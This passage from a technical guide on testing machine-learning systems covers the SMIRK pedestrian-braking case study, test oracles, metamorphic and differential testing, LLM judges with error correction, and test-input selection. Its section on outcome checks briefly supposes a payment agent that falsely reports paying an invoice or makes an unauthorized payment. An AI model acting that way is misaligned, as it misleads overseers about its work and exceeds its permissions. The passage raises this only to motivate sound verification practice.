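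The last row of the table has two limits because the published documents give different figures. The written requirement is that at most 1% of five-picture sequences contain more than one miss, but the limit in the test results is 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues report that it met all the requirements and do not explain the difference, which may be a clerical error.

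### The construction worker

The overall miss rate of 3.2% is less than half the permitted 7%, but the rate varies considerably between the three verification figures, each tested with about 69,300 pictures across all distances.

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with monitor | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
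| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses, all of which happened within 50 m. Most of the boy's misses happened more than 80 m away, beyond the range of the requirements, where he fills only a few pixels. If the worker appears in about a third of the close pictures, SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit.

Whether this breaks a requirement depends on how one reads the requirements. The 7% limit applies to pedestrians as a whole, and SMIRK met it. Under a separate requirement, SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 m whatever their appearance, but this requirement has no numerical threshold. Borg and colleagues looked most closely at children, whom they called the "most troublesome slice", and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 m. The worker's rate was about ten times as high, but they did not examine it separately.

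The difference between these rows is more likely due to clothing than to sex. The project's table labels them "males" and "females", but each row contains a single adult figure, so the labels could equally be "construction worker" and "businesswoman". In the developers' tests, the monitor added 10 misses for a man in business casual and 11 for a woman in casual clothes. The autoencoder's training pictures showed two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, and nobody dressed for construction work.

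The monitor worked as designed when it rejected the worker, because he looked unlike the training data. Yet the project's specification lists male road workers among the pedestrians SMIRK must handle. Adding the worker to the training pictures would probably help, but testers would then need a different worker to check whether the monitor had learned to accept such clothes or only this one figure.

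### Testing the whole product

For the system tests, the complete product drove a simulated Audi A4. The team described each pedestrian scenario by six properties: the figure, its starting side, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. This gave 2,430 combinations, from which a program selected 25. In another 13 scenarios, chosen from 324, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid crossed the road. The testers then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to every numerical value.

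SMIRK had to brake in every pedestrian scenario and never brake for a shape. It passed every test, including the repeats. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began braking as soon as the radar reported a collision less than four seconds away, and it avoided a collision in 23. The detector took at most 52 milliseconds per picture, within the 100 milliseconds allowed.

The two collisions counted as passes because the tests required the car to brake but not to avoid a collision. In one, a pedestrian started 15 m from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and braking reduced the speed to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s, hit her at 15.99 m/s.

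Borg and colleagues attribute the second result to the short distance, but that alone does not seem to explain it. A car that immediately braked at 8 metres per second squared would have slowed to about 3.4 metres per second by the time it reached her. Perhaps the radar's warning came late, or the brakes responded late. The testers measured the delay from the radar's first warning to the brake command, so neither problem would affect their figure of zero.

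The selection of scenarios also has gaps. The team intended the 25 scenarios to include every pair of values, such as each figure with each walking direction. But six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it. None of the 13 object scenarios has a stationary object in the road, although a traffic cone standing there seems an obvious case to test.

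Some published details are inconsistent too. The scenario list has the car in the sixth scenario travelling at 15 to 20 metres per second, but the results give its starting speed as 3.73. Readers have to consult the test scripts to find out which conditions a verdict refers to.

### How SMIRK could miss pedestrians and still brake

The 3.2% miss rate in pictures is consistent with 25 successes out of 25 in the system tests, partly because the two kinds of test count different things. The picture test counts every frame of a pedestrian's walk, including those with no threat of a collision. In the system tests, SMIRK needed one confirmed detection after the radar warning to start braking. It got this from the first picture each time, so a miss in a later picture could not delay the start.

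Many of the detector's own misses also happened where they matter little. In the verification pictures, it missed 165 pedestrians within 50 m and 165 who were partly cut off by the edge of the picture, very probably the same ones. Someone at the edge of the picture at close range is usually not yet in the car's path, or has already left it. If the detector misses a pedestrian who is in the path, a car at 15 metres per second travels only 1.5 m before the detector can try again with the next picture.

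The misses the monitor added are more worrying. Only 61 of the 2,762 involved a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, so nearly all the others were in full view. Rejection is also permanent, so if the monitor rejects the construction worker in the first picture after the radar warning, SMIRK will not brake for him, however clearly he appears in the next one.

The system tests offered few chances to observe such a failure. The worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs with the repeats. If the monitor rejected him in 8.5% of first pictures, independently each time, SMIRK would still pass all eight runs about half the time (0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49). SMIRK could therefore pass every run and still have a serious weakness with the worker. Testers would need many more runs with him to put a useful upper bound on the failure rate.

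### What the simulated road left out

The basic shapes were meant to be unfamiliar to the system, but the developers included cylinders in the training pictures because the detector could not otherwise learn to tell pedestrians from basic shapes. They also used cylinders to tune the monitor. The system tests contain no cylinders, which avoids the most direct overlap, but they do contain spheres and cones, which come from the same catalogue of plain geometric objects and which the developers had used in their own tests. Only five of the 13 object scenarios contain a cube or a pyramid, the shapes reserved for verification. Success with these shapes is weak evidence of how the system would handle a deer or a fallen branch.

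The team switched the monitor off within 10 m because the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range, which they attribute to a shortage of close-up training pictures. Only the detector and the fixed rules can therefore respond to a ball that rolls out just in front of the car. The same is true whenever the car closes on an object at less than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), because the four-second warning then comes within 10 m, though false braking is less dangerous at such a low speed.

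The simulated radar was also simplified. All pedestrians had the same radar signature (the pattern of reflections the radar receives), and all the shapes shared a single spherical signature. The radar determines when SMIRK uses the camera, so this simplification affects the timing of every scenario. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

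They also describe the simulated scenes as having "barely any variation" apart from moving clouds. Nothing appears on or beside the road unless it is scripted, so the detector was never tested on a signpost, a parked bicycle or the shadow of a tree. The tests therefore showed no ghost braking only for four kinds of shape, each crossing an otherwise empty road in good light.

The campaign also excluded equipment faults. RISE explains that the project assumed compliance with ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and did not try to demonstrate it. None of the listed system tests involves unplugging the camera, freezing its picture or delaying the detector's output.

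## How can a tester judge an output when the right answer is unknown?

A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is acceptable. Learned components often lack one, since nobody can calculate the correct summary of a contract or the one right moment for a car to brake. Testers work around this test oracle problem by checking something observable that is related to correctness, though each kind of check misses certain faults.

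### Labelled references

The most direct oracle is a set of inputs labelled in advance with the right answers. SMIRK's testers got these labels automatically because the simulator recorded where each pedestrian stood, but in most fields experts have to write them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,042 legal questions written by students and a legal team. Reviewers edited 93% of the questions at least once before approving them. If a label is wrong, a correct output fails the test. In most areas of law only one specialist checked the answers, so the rate of disagreement between specialists is unknown.

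The form of the question matters too. The best of 15 models chose the right option in 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores measure different things, but they ranked the models in almost the same order. A simple multiple-choice test may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, but still make its written advice look far better than it is.

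Labels reveal errors even when the output is confident and plausible, but only on labelled inputs. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that many teams have no labels. A team that builds on a ready-made language model needs no labelled data for training, so it usually has none for testing either.

### Metamorphic relations

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can find a fault in a squaring function by comparing its outputs for the two, without knowing any squares. One relation works for any number of inputs, so using it takes much less work than labelling each input with the right answer.

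The table shows an invented test of an emergency brake like SMIRK. The radar warns of an object four seconds ahead, and the camera takes ten pictures a second.

| Part of the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source input | Car at 15 m/s on a straight, single-lane road; a woman steps out from the right |
| Source output | Braking starts 58 m from her |
| Change | Mirror the whole scene, including the sun and shadows, so that she comes from the left |
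| Expected relation | Braking starts at the same distance |
| Tolerance | 3 m, the distance the car travels between one picture and the next but one |
| Follow-up output | Braking starts 49 m from her |
| Verdict | Violation: the difference is 9 m, or six pictures |

The tester needs a tolerance because even two runs of the same scene may differ slightly. If it is too narrow, chance differences count as faults, and if it is too wide, real faults pass.

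Both runs would pass a test that checks only whether the car hits the woman. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 m to stop, so it stops well short of her. But when she came from the left, the car travelled 11 m between the radar warning at 60 m and the start of braking. If she stepped out only 20 m ahead and the delay were the same, the car would start braking 9 m from her and hit her at 9 metres per second. When she comes from the right, the delay is only 2 m, so the car would stop in time.

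A relation can be wrong because the change to the input may alter the right answer. Suppose a tester adds rain to the scene and expects the car to brake at the same distance. A car that correctly brakes earlier on a wet road would fail this test. A better relation is that the car must brake no later than it did without rain.

With text, many small changes to the input can make it wrong to expect the same output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym. This should not change the answer to a factual question, but if "The movie was great" becomes "The movie was superb", a program that rates how positive a review is may rightly give a higher score. Under another relation in the paper, adding a spelling mistake should not change the answer, but in one case the mistake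 turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul".

Two outputs can also be consistent but both wrong. If the detector fails to recognize the woman from either side, the car hits her without braking in both runs, and the relation still holds.

To find out how often this happens, Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to the language models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. A program changed each input, submitted both versions and compared the answers. For free text, it treated two answers as equivalent if another model gave them a similarity score above 0.8. In about 561,000 comparisons, the average violation rate was 18%, but rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

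The researchers chose labeled data, so they could also check whether the answer to the original input was correct. The percentages are rounded.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relations missed 27 of the 37 wrong original answers. In 11% of the comparisons, the outputs violated a relation even though the original answer was right. A labelled test on the original inputs would have missed these violations.

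The researchers examined more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The false alarms arose most often because the program had changed the meaning of the input too much or too little. At the level the researchers chose, the tolerance also discarded 25% of the real violations in a trial sample. All three models are old, and current ones would probably violate fewer relations. The false alarms are likely to persist, since they come mainly from the ambiguity of language and were about equally common for all three models.

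### Comparing several systems

In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to two or more systems and investigates any difference between their outputs. It is a natural way to check an update because the old version is available for comparison.

A difference between two systems' outputs does not show which system is right. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in simulator tests that compare versions of a self-driving system. The researchers added metamorphic relations and searched for traffic scenes in which one version violated a relation much more severely than the other. Such a scene suggests the update made the driving better or worse, not just different.

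Differential testing cannot reveal a mistake that all the systems share, and language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. So if both models are wrong on 100 questions, comparing their answers flags about 40 of them, rather than the 67 it would flag if the errors were random.

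Using a second model from another company helps less than testers might expect. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. If that trend has continued, differential testing with today's models misses more errors than these figures suggest.

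### Rules and outcomes

Some outputs are unacceptable whatever the right answer is. A dose cannot be negative, a quoted total must equal the sum of the items, and an assistant must not reveal another patient's record number. Software can check such rules on every output without labels. These checks miss any wrong output that satisfies the rules, such as a plausible dose that is twice what the patient needs.

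Rules are easiest to write when they check a single reply. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated conversations to study their company's ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. A simple check could detect a reply in Vietnamese to an English-speaking customer. A check for items the assistant had wrongly added to the basket would have to compare the basket with what the customer had said several messages earlier.

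For a complete product, the tester can check the outcome, such as whether a car hit anyone or whether money went to someone who should not have received it. This works well for *agents*, language models that act by operating other software. Suppose an agent has to pay one invoice of €400 from an account holding €5,000. Afterwards the account should hold €4,600, the records should show one payment to the right supplier, and nothing else should have changed. The tester has to check the records because the agent may report that it has paid the invoice when it has not. The comparison has to cover all the records before and after, because the agent could also have made an unauthorized payment.

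An outcome check does not cover the steps the agent took. An agent that pays the right amount but skips a required approval leaves the same balance as one that asked for approval, so the tester also has to check the approval log. Runs in which the agent nearly failed also pass. Zhang and colleagues note that checking the final database cannot show where in a conversation the behaviour went wrong.

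The tester also has to choose the right outcome to check. SMIRK's test required only braking, so SMIRK passed two runs that ended in collisions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, a customer with a drink in the basket mentions a dairy allergy and confirms the order in the same message. If the tester checks only that an order exists, an assistant that ignores the allergy passes.

### Human raters and model judges

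Whether a paragraph of advice is harmful or misleading usually depends on its meaning, so someone has to read it. Human raters work from written criteria, and they miss things. Zhang and colleagues had two people read the same 80 conversations without seeing any automatic scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, but since most conversations had no defect, two people marking at random at these rates would have agreed on 74%. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

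κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.61

In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. A test that relies on one reader may therefore undercount failures.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads an output and scores it against written criteria. It costs far less than a person and can read every output. RAND, a research organization, found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for these judges, and the best one did about as well as a small group of non-experts.

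Some errors by model judges are systematic. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, these judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, and can favour longer outputs or a particular style. In *Skewed Score* (2025), the institute's researchers Dubois, Coppock and colleagues propose a statistical model that treats the grader as one influence on a score. A tester can use it to compare two products and estimate the judge's bias from the same data. Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

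The reliability of LLM judges also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges detect explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe financial advice.

The most worrying results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four automatic safety judges on answers that five attack methods had drawn from four models. Measured against more than 6,000 human labels, the judges did little better than chance on average. Earlier studies had found high agreement between judges and people, but they used answers more like the ones the judges had learned from. The new test was also unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

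A judge's findings also have to affect the verdict. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues' automatic release check flagged nothing, while a human reader found 23 defects. The judge could detect such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the basket or with confirming an order. But its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The release check did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The failure to flag any defects therefore came more from how the test was connected than from a weak judge. Nobody measured how many of the 125 notes were false alarms.

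### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the outputs that a judge has scored, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The outputs it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

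Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on improving the safety of models that accept spoken input, provides real counts for a worked example. People and a model judge each labelled 500 responses.

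| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The sensitivity is 183/186, or 98.4%, and the specificity is 271/314, or 86.3%. Now suppose that this judge flags 179 out of 1,000 responses from a new product, an observed failure rate of 17.9%:

true rate = (0.179 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.847 ≈ 0.05

The true rate is about 5%, and most of the flagged responses are false alarms. The next table compares this judge with an invented, more lenient one with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

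| True failure rate | Reported by the *SARSteer* judge | Reported by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 17.9% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 30.6% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 31.0% |

When the true rate is 5%, the lenient judge reports almost exactly that rate, but only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. Judge errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If developers cut the true rate from 20% to 5%, a reduction of three quarters, the rate reported by the *SARSteer* judge falls by only about two fifths.

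The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance. Here *o* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity. The judge scored *n* outputs in the test, and people labelled *a* acceptable and *b* bad outputs to measure its errors:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/a + t² × se(1 − se)/b] / (se + sp − 1)²

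In the example, this gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 10% around the estimate of 5%. Even if the judge scored a million more responses, the margin would still be about four percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, so the tester should have people label a larger number of acceptable responses.

A tester is sometimes better off without the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better than the labels alone.

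The correction is also unreliable when a judge is close to guessing, because the denominator is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a small denominator makes the correction unstable. With sensitivity and specificity both at 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the result. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, which makes the denominator zero, so no formula could have recovered the coffee assistant's 23 defects from its release check.

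The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the tested system's failure rate changes. But a new model or a new kind of attack can change the judge's error rates, as happened in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and the tester then needs new human labels.

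## How are test inputs chosen from a space too large to cover?

Suppose a tester describes a road scene by ten conditions, such as the light, the weather and the pedestrian's clothing, and allows four values for each. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different scenes. At one minute per simulated run, testing them all would take about two years, and an eleventh condition with four values would make it about eight years. This count is too low, because speed, brightness and many other conditions vary continuously. Testers can run only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so what they can conclude from the results depends on how they choose those inputs.

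### Partitions and boundaries

Testers usually begin by *partitioning* the operational design domain, or dividing it into parts where they expect the product to behave similarly. For an emergency brake, they might divide lighting conditions into daylight, dusk, street lighting and darkness, and test a few scenes from each. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, partitions the surroundings of an automatic train by listing what can occur on or near the track, the properties of each item, and how the items relate to each other. These relations help testers leave out impossible scenes, such as snowfall in a heatwave.

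Each part is a guess that the product will handle all the inputs in it the same way, but a learned component can behave unevenly within a part, as the cars in the IIHS tests did under different levels of street lighting. No specification shows where the component's behaviour changes, so testers should try several inputs from each part and split the part if the results differ.

*Boundary values* are inputs at the edge of a part and just to either side. Programmers often make mistakes there, for example by writing "less than" where the requirement is "at most". SMIRK's monitor switches off within 10 m, so a tester could trigger the radar warning when the object is 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 m away. The detector also has boundaries, such as the density of fog at which it stops recognizing a pedestrian. No document states these, so the tester has to find them, for example by thickening the fog step by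 step, and they may shift with the pedestrian's clothing and distance.

### Covering combinations

Some failures occur only when certain conditions coincide. In *pairwise testing*, the tester chooses a set of tests in which every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition. Three conditions with two values each give eight possible scenes, but four tests cover all the pairs:

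| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Adult |

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four values each contain 720 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them. A known set of 26 tests covers all 720, compared with more than a million possible scenes. Bryce, Lei and colleagues give an example in which 20 conditions with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 tests to cover all pairs. The method suits black-box testing because the tester needs to know only the conditions and their values.

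None of the four tests in the table includes a child on a wet road at night, so a brake that fails only when all three conditions coincide would pass every test. With ten conditions that each have four possible values, there are 7,680 combinations of three values. Each test covers 120 of them, so 26 tests can cover at most 3,120, or 41%. The same 26 tests can cover at most 10% of the combinations of four values.

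Testers can cover larger combinations with *t-way testing*, where *t* is the number of conditions considered together. Pairwise testing is the case *t* = 2. Colbourn gives a set of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten conditions with two values each. If each condition has four values, *t*-way coverage needs at least 4ᵗ tests, which is 64 for three-way coverage, 256 for four-way and 4,096 for six-way.

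Evidence from ordinary software suggests that testing combinations of only a few input values (a small *t*) finds most failures. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) examined a web server in which single values caused about 40% of the failures and pairs caused another 30%. Together, single values, pairs and triples caused almost 90%. The researchers had not yet seen a failure that needed seven conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore considers tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

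These results may not carry over to learned components. A programmer's rule usually involves a few conditions, whereas a neural network combines thousands of pixel values. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) nevertheless describes combination testing as a good fit for object detectors. It also notes that a fault may depend on more than *t* conditions, so testers typically add random inputs.

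Tests may miss an occasional failure even in a combination they cover, as SMIRK's few runs with the construction worker could have done. Testers also have to reduce continuous conditions to a few values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, and may miss a failure that occurs between those values.

Wiesbrock objects that combination testing ignores how often each condition occurs. He imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test with 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. Both tests are carried out correctly, but at most one of these figures can match the accuracy the customer will see. Combination tests can reveal which combinations cause failures, but their pass rate does not predict the pass rate in use.

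### Searching for failures

The methods so far fix the list of tests in advance. In *search-based testing*, a program uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones:

1. Describe a scenario by a few parameters, such as the car's speed, the light and the distance at which a pedestrian steps out.
2. Run some random scenarios in a simulator.
3. Score each run by how close it came to harm.
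4. Keep the worst scenarios and create new ones by changing their parameters slightly or combining two of them.
5. Run the new scenarios, score them and repeat until the time runs out.

The next table shows a short search with an invented emergency brake. The brake takes 0.3 seconds to react by day and 0.8 seconds at dusk, then slows the car at 8 metres per second squared. The search program receives none of these figures, only the gap between the car and the pedestrian once the car has stopped.

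| Round | Speed | Pedestrian steps out at | Light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 35 m | Day | 25.8 m |
| 1 | 12 m/s | 40 m | Day | 27.4 m |
| 1 | 16 m/s | 30 m | Day | 9.2 m |
| 2 | 17 m/s | 30 m | Day | 6.8 m |
| 2 | 16 m/s | 27 m | Day | 6.2 m |
| 2 | 16 m/s | 30 m | Dusk | 1.2 m |
| 3 | 17 m/s | 30 m | Dusk | Collision at 5 m/s |

After the first round, the program varied the scenario with the smallest gap. Changing the light reduced the gap most, so the program kept the dusk scene and raised the speed. This works only because the score is graded. If the program had recorded just "collision" or "no collision", the first six runs would have had the same score, and the program would have had no basis for choosing which to vary.

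A search can also get stuck on one weakness. This search might spend the rest of its time on fast cars at dusk and never test reflective clothing. DeepHyperion, a search tool, looks for a large and varied set of scenarios, using features that suit the application. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) left DeepHyperion out of a comparison because nobody had defined such features for the environments under test, and the researchers lacked the expertise to define them.

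Without limits on the parameters, the program will also find collisions that no brake could prevent. A car travelling at 16 m/s needs 16 m to stop even if it reacts instantly, so a collision with a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead does not show whether the brake works properly. Testers can exclude such scenes by calculating whether an ideal brake would have avoided the collision.

The share of a search's runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the product fails in use, because the search is designed to spend most of its runs near failures it has already found. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the product does not necessarily fail in 30% of real situations. The 300 collisions may even be slight variations on one weakness. If the next version produces only 200, it may be safer, or the search may have found fewer by chance. To estimate a failure rate, testers need a sample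 that reflects how often each situation occurs in use.

### Diversity and neuron coverage

Sometimes the tester has a large pool of inputs, such as a million pictures from a car's camera, but can label only a few hundred. One approach is to choose pictures that differ as much as possible, since near-duplicates are likely to reveal the same faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, looked for a way to measure difference without using the tested model's internals or outputs.

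Their best measure was *geometric diversity*. A separate, ready-made image network turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. If the matrix V has one row of these numbers per picture, the diversity of the set S is

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged, and det is the determinant. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second picture is more like the first, with features (0.8, 0.6), the diversity falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical pictures have a diversity of zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first.

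To see whether diverse sets reveal more faults, the researchers drew 60 random sets of pictures at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for six pairings of a model with a data set. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, because many errors have the same cause. To check the grouping, they retrained two models on most of the errors in one group at a time. The retrained models got 67% and 69% of that group's remaining pictures right on average, but 28% and 30% of those in other groups.

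Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of size and pairing. Seven white-box measures had such a correlation in only 18 of 210 cases, and one of them, neuron coverage, in two of 30. But the correlations for diversity were modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 in four of the six pairings, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings.

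A later comparison is less favourable to diversity. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 methods to choose sets of 50 to 200 inputs. The table gives the average number of errors in the chosen sets, which had 125 inputs on average. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the chosen inputs and the whole pool.

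| Method | Errors found, classification | Errors found, steering | Misjudged accuracy, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16 | 38 | 2 points |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 38 | 2 points |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 66 | 14 points |
| Model's uncertainty | 59 | not tested | 36 points |
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | not tested | 73 points |

Choosing inputs for geometric diversity revealed no more errors than choosing them at random. It still did no better when the researchers grouped the errors into faults, as both methods averaged about four faults per set. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because a modest correlation between diversity and faults among random sets does not guarantee that choosing the most diverse set will reveal many more faults.

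The uncertainty method chooses inputs for which the model gives several answers similar probabilities, so it works only if the product outputs those probabilities. *Distance-based surprise* compares the network's internal activity on each input with its activity on training examples. It selects inputs near the border between two answers, where mistakes are common, but requires access to the network's internals and the training data. It found the most errors but gave by far the worst estimate of accuracy, so a tester who wants to find errors and also estimate accuracy needs two separate sets of inputs.

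Results are similar for software that analyses program code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), random selection found about 80 failures among 200 inputs in one task. Methods based on diversity found about as many, while the best methods based on surprise found about 119. Some newer methods combine the two ideas. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes DeepGD, which selects inputs using both geometric diversity and uncertainty, and reports that retraining on these inputs improves accuracy more than retraining on inputs selected using either criterion alone.

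Choosing diverse inputs may be more useful for products built on language models, where testers often can't see the model's internals or probabilities. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon and Feldt (2025) measured how much the text of each new input differed from inputs they had already tried, and considered whether those earlier tests had passed or failed. They found failures with fewer tests and obtained more varied outputs.

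Neuron coverage did worse than random choice in the 22 classification settings above but was the best method overall for finding errors in the eight steering settings. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. A test set of only difficult inputs may find many faults but leave most ordinary behaviour untested. They also cite earlier work in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural inputs and was sometimes associated with finding fewer faults.

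They found a more basic defect in a newer measure, neural coverage, based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. The measure's inventors avoided this by counting only tests that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same pictures changed the score by up to 10%.

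The case for coverage is stronger when a program uses it to generate new inputs. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with pictures that a model classifies correctly and alters them with fog, rain, blur or changes of brightness. It uses coverage to guide further changes, much as a search uses closeness to harm. After the models were retrained on altered pictures that had caused errors, their accuracy on other altered pictures rose by an average of 78 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test pictures fell by only 0.4.

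All 84 setups in that comparison used some form of coverage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the coverage and how much from the fog and blur. The seven measures gave similar gains, but the fastest took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days. The results also depended on how the program chose its starting pictures. One existing strategy found errors from only 7% of the available pictures and another from 65%, while a new strategy that spread the effort more evenly found them from 78%.

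### Inputs that are impossible or have no right answer

A program that generates inputs can produce a pedestrian inside a wall or a picture of nothing recognizable. An error on such an input may not matter. Removing impossible inputs can also leave gaps in combination tests. If one of 26 tests pairs snowfall with a heatwave, deleting that test also removes any of its 44 other pairs that appear in no other test. The program therefore needs a list of the impossible pairs before it builds the set.

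Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated pictures are valid, meaning that a person could confidently give them one of the labels in the task. They tested five generators on handwritten digits and house numbers, and four of them on photographs. Two of the generators change individual pixels, two others (Sinvad and Feature Perturbations) use generative image models, and the fifth, DeepJanus, redraws digits as adjustable outlines. Every generated picture had caused an error in the tested model, and two of the 220 participants judged each one.

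Two automatic validity checks, which work much like SMIRK's monitor, accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. The checks rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers because the images were black and white, but people considered 61% of them valid. With photographs, the checks accepted everything from Sinvad, but people accepted only 60% of the pictures on which the two judges agreed.

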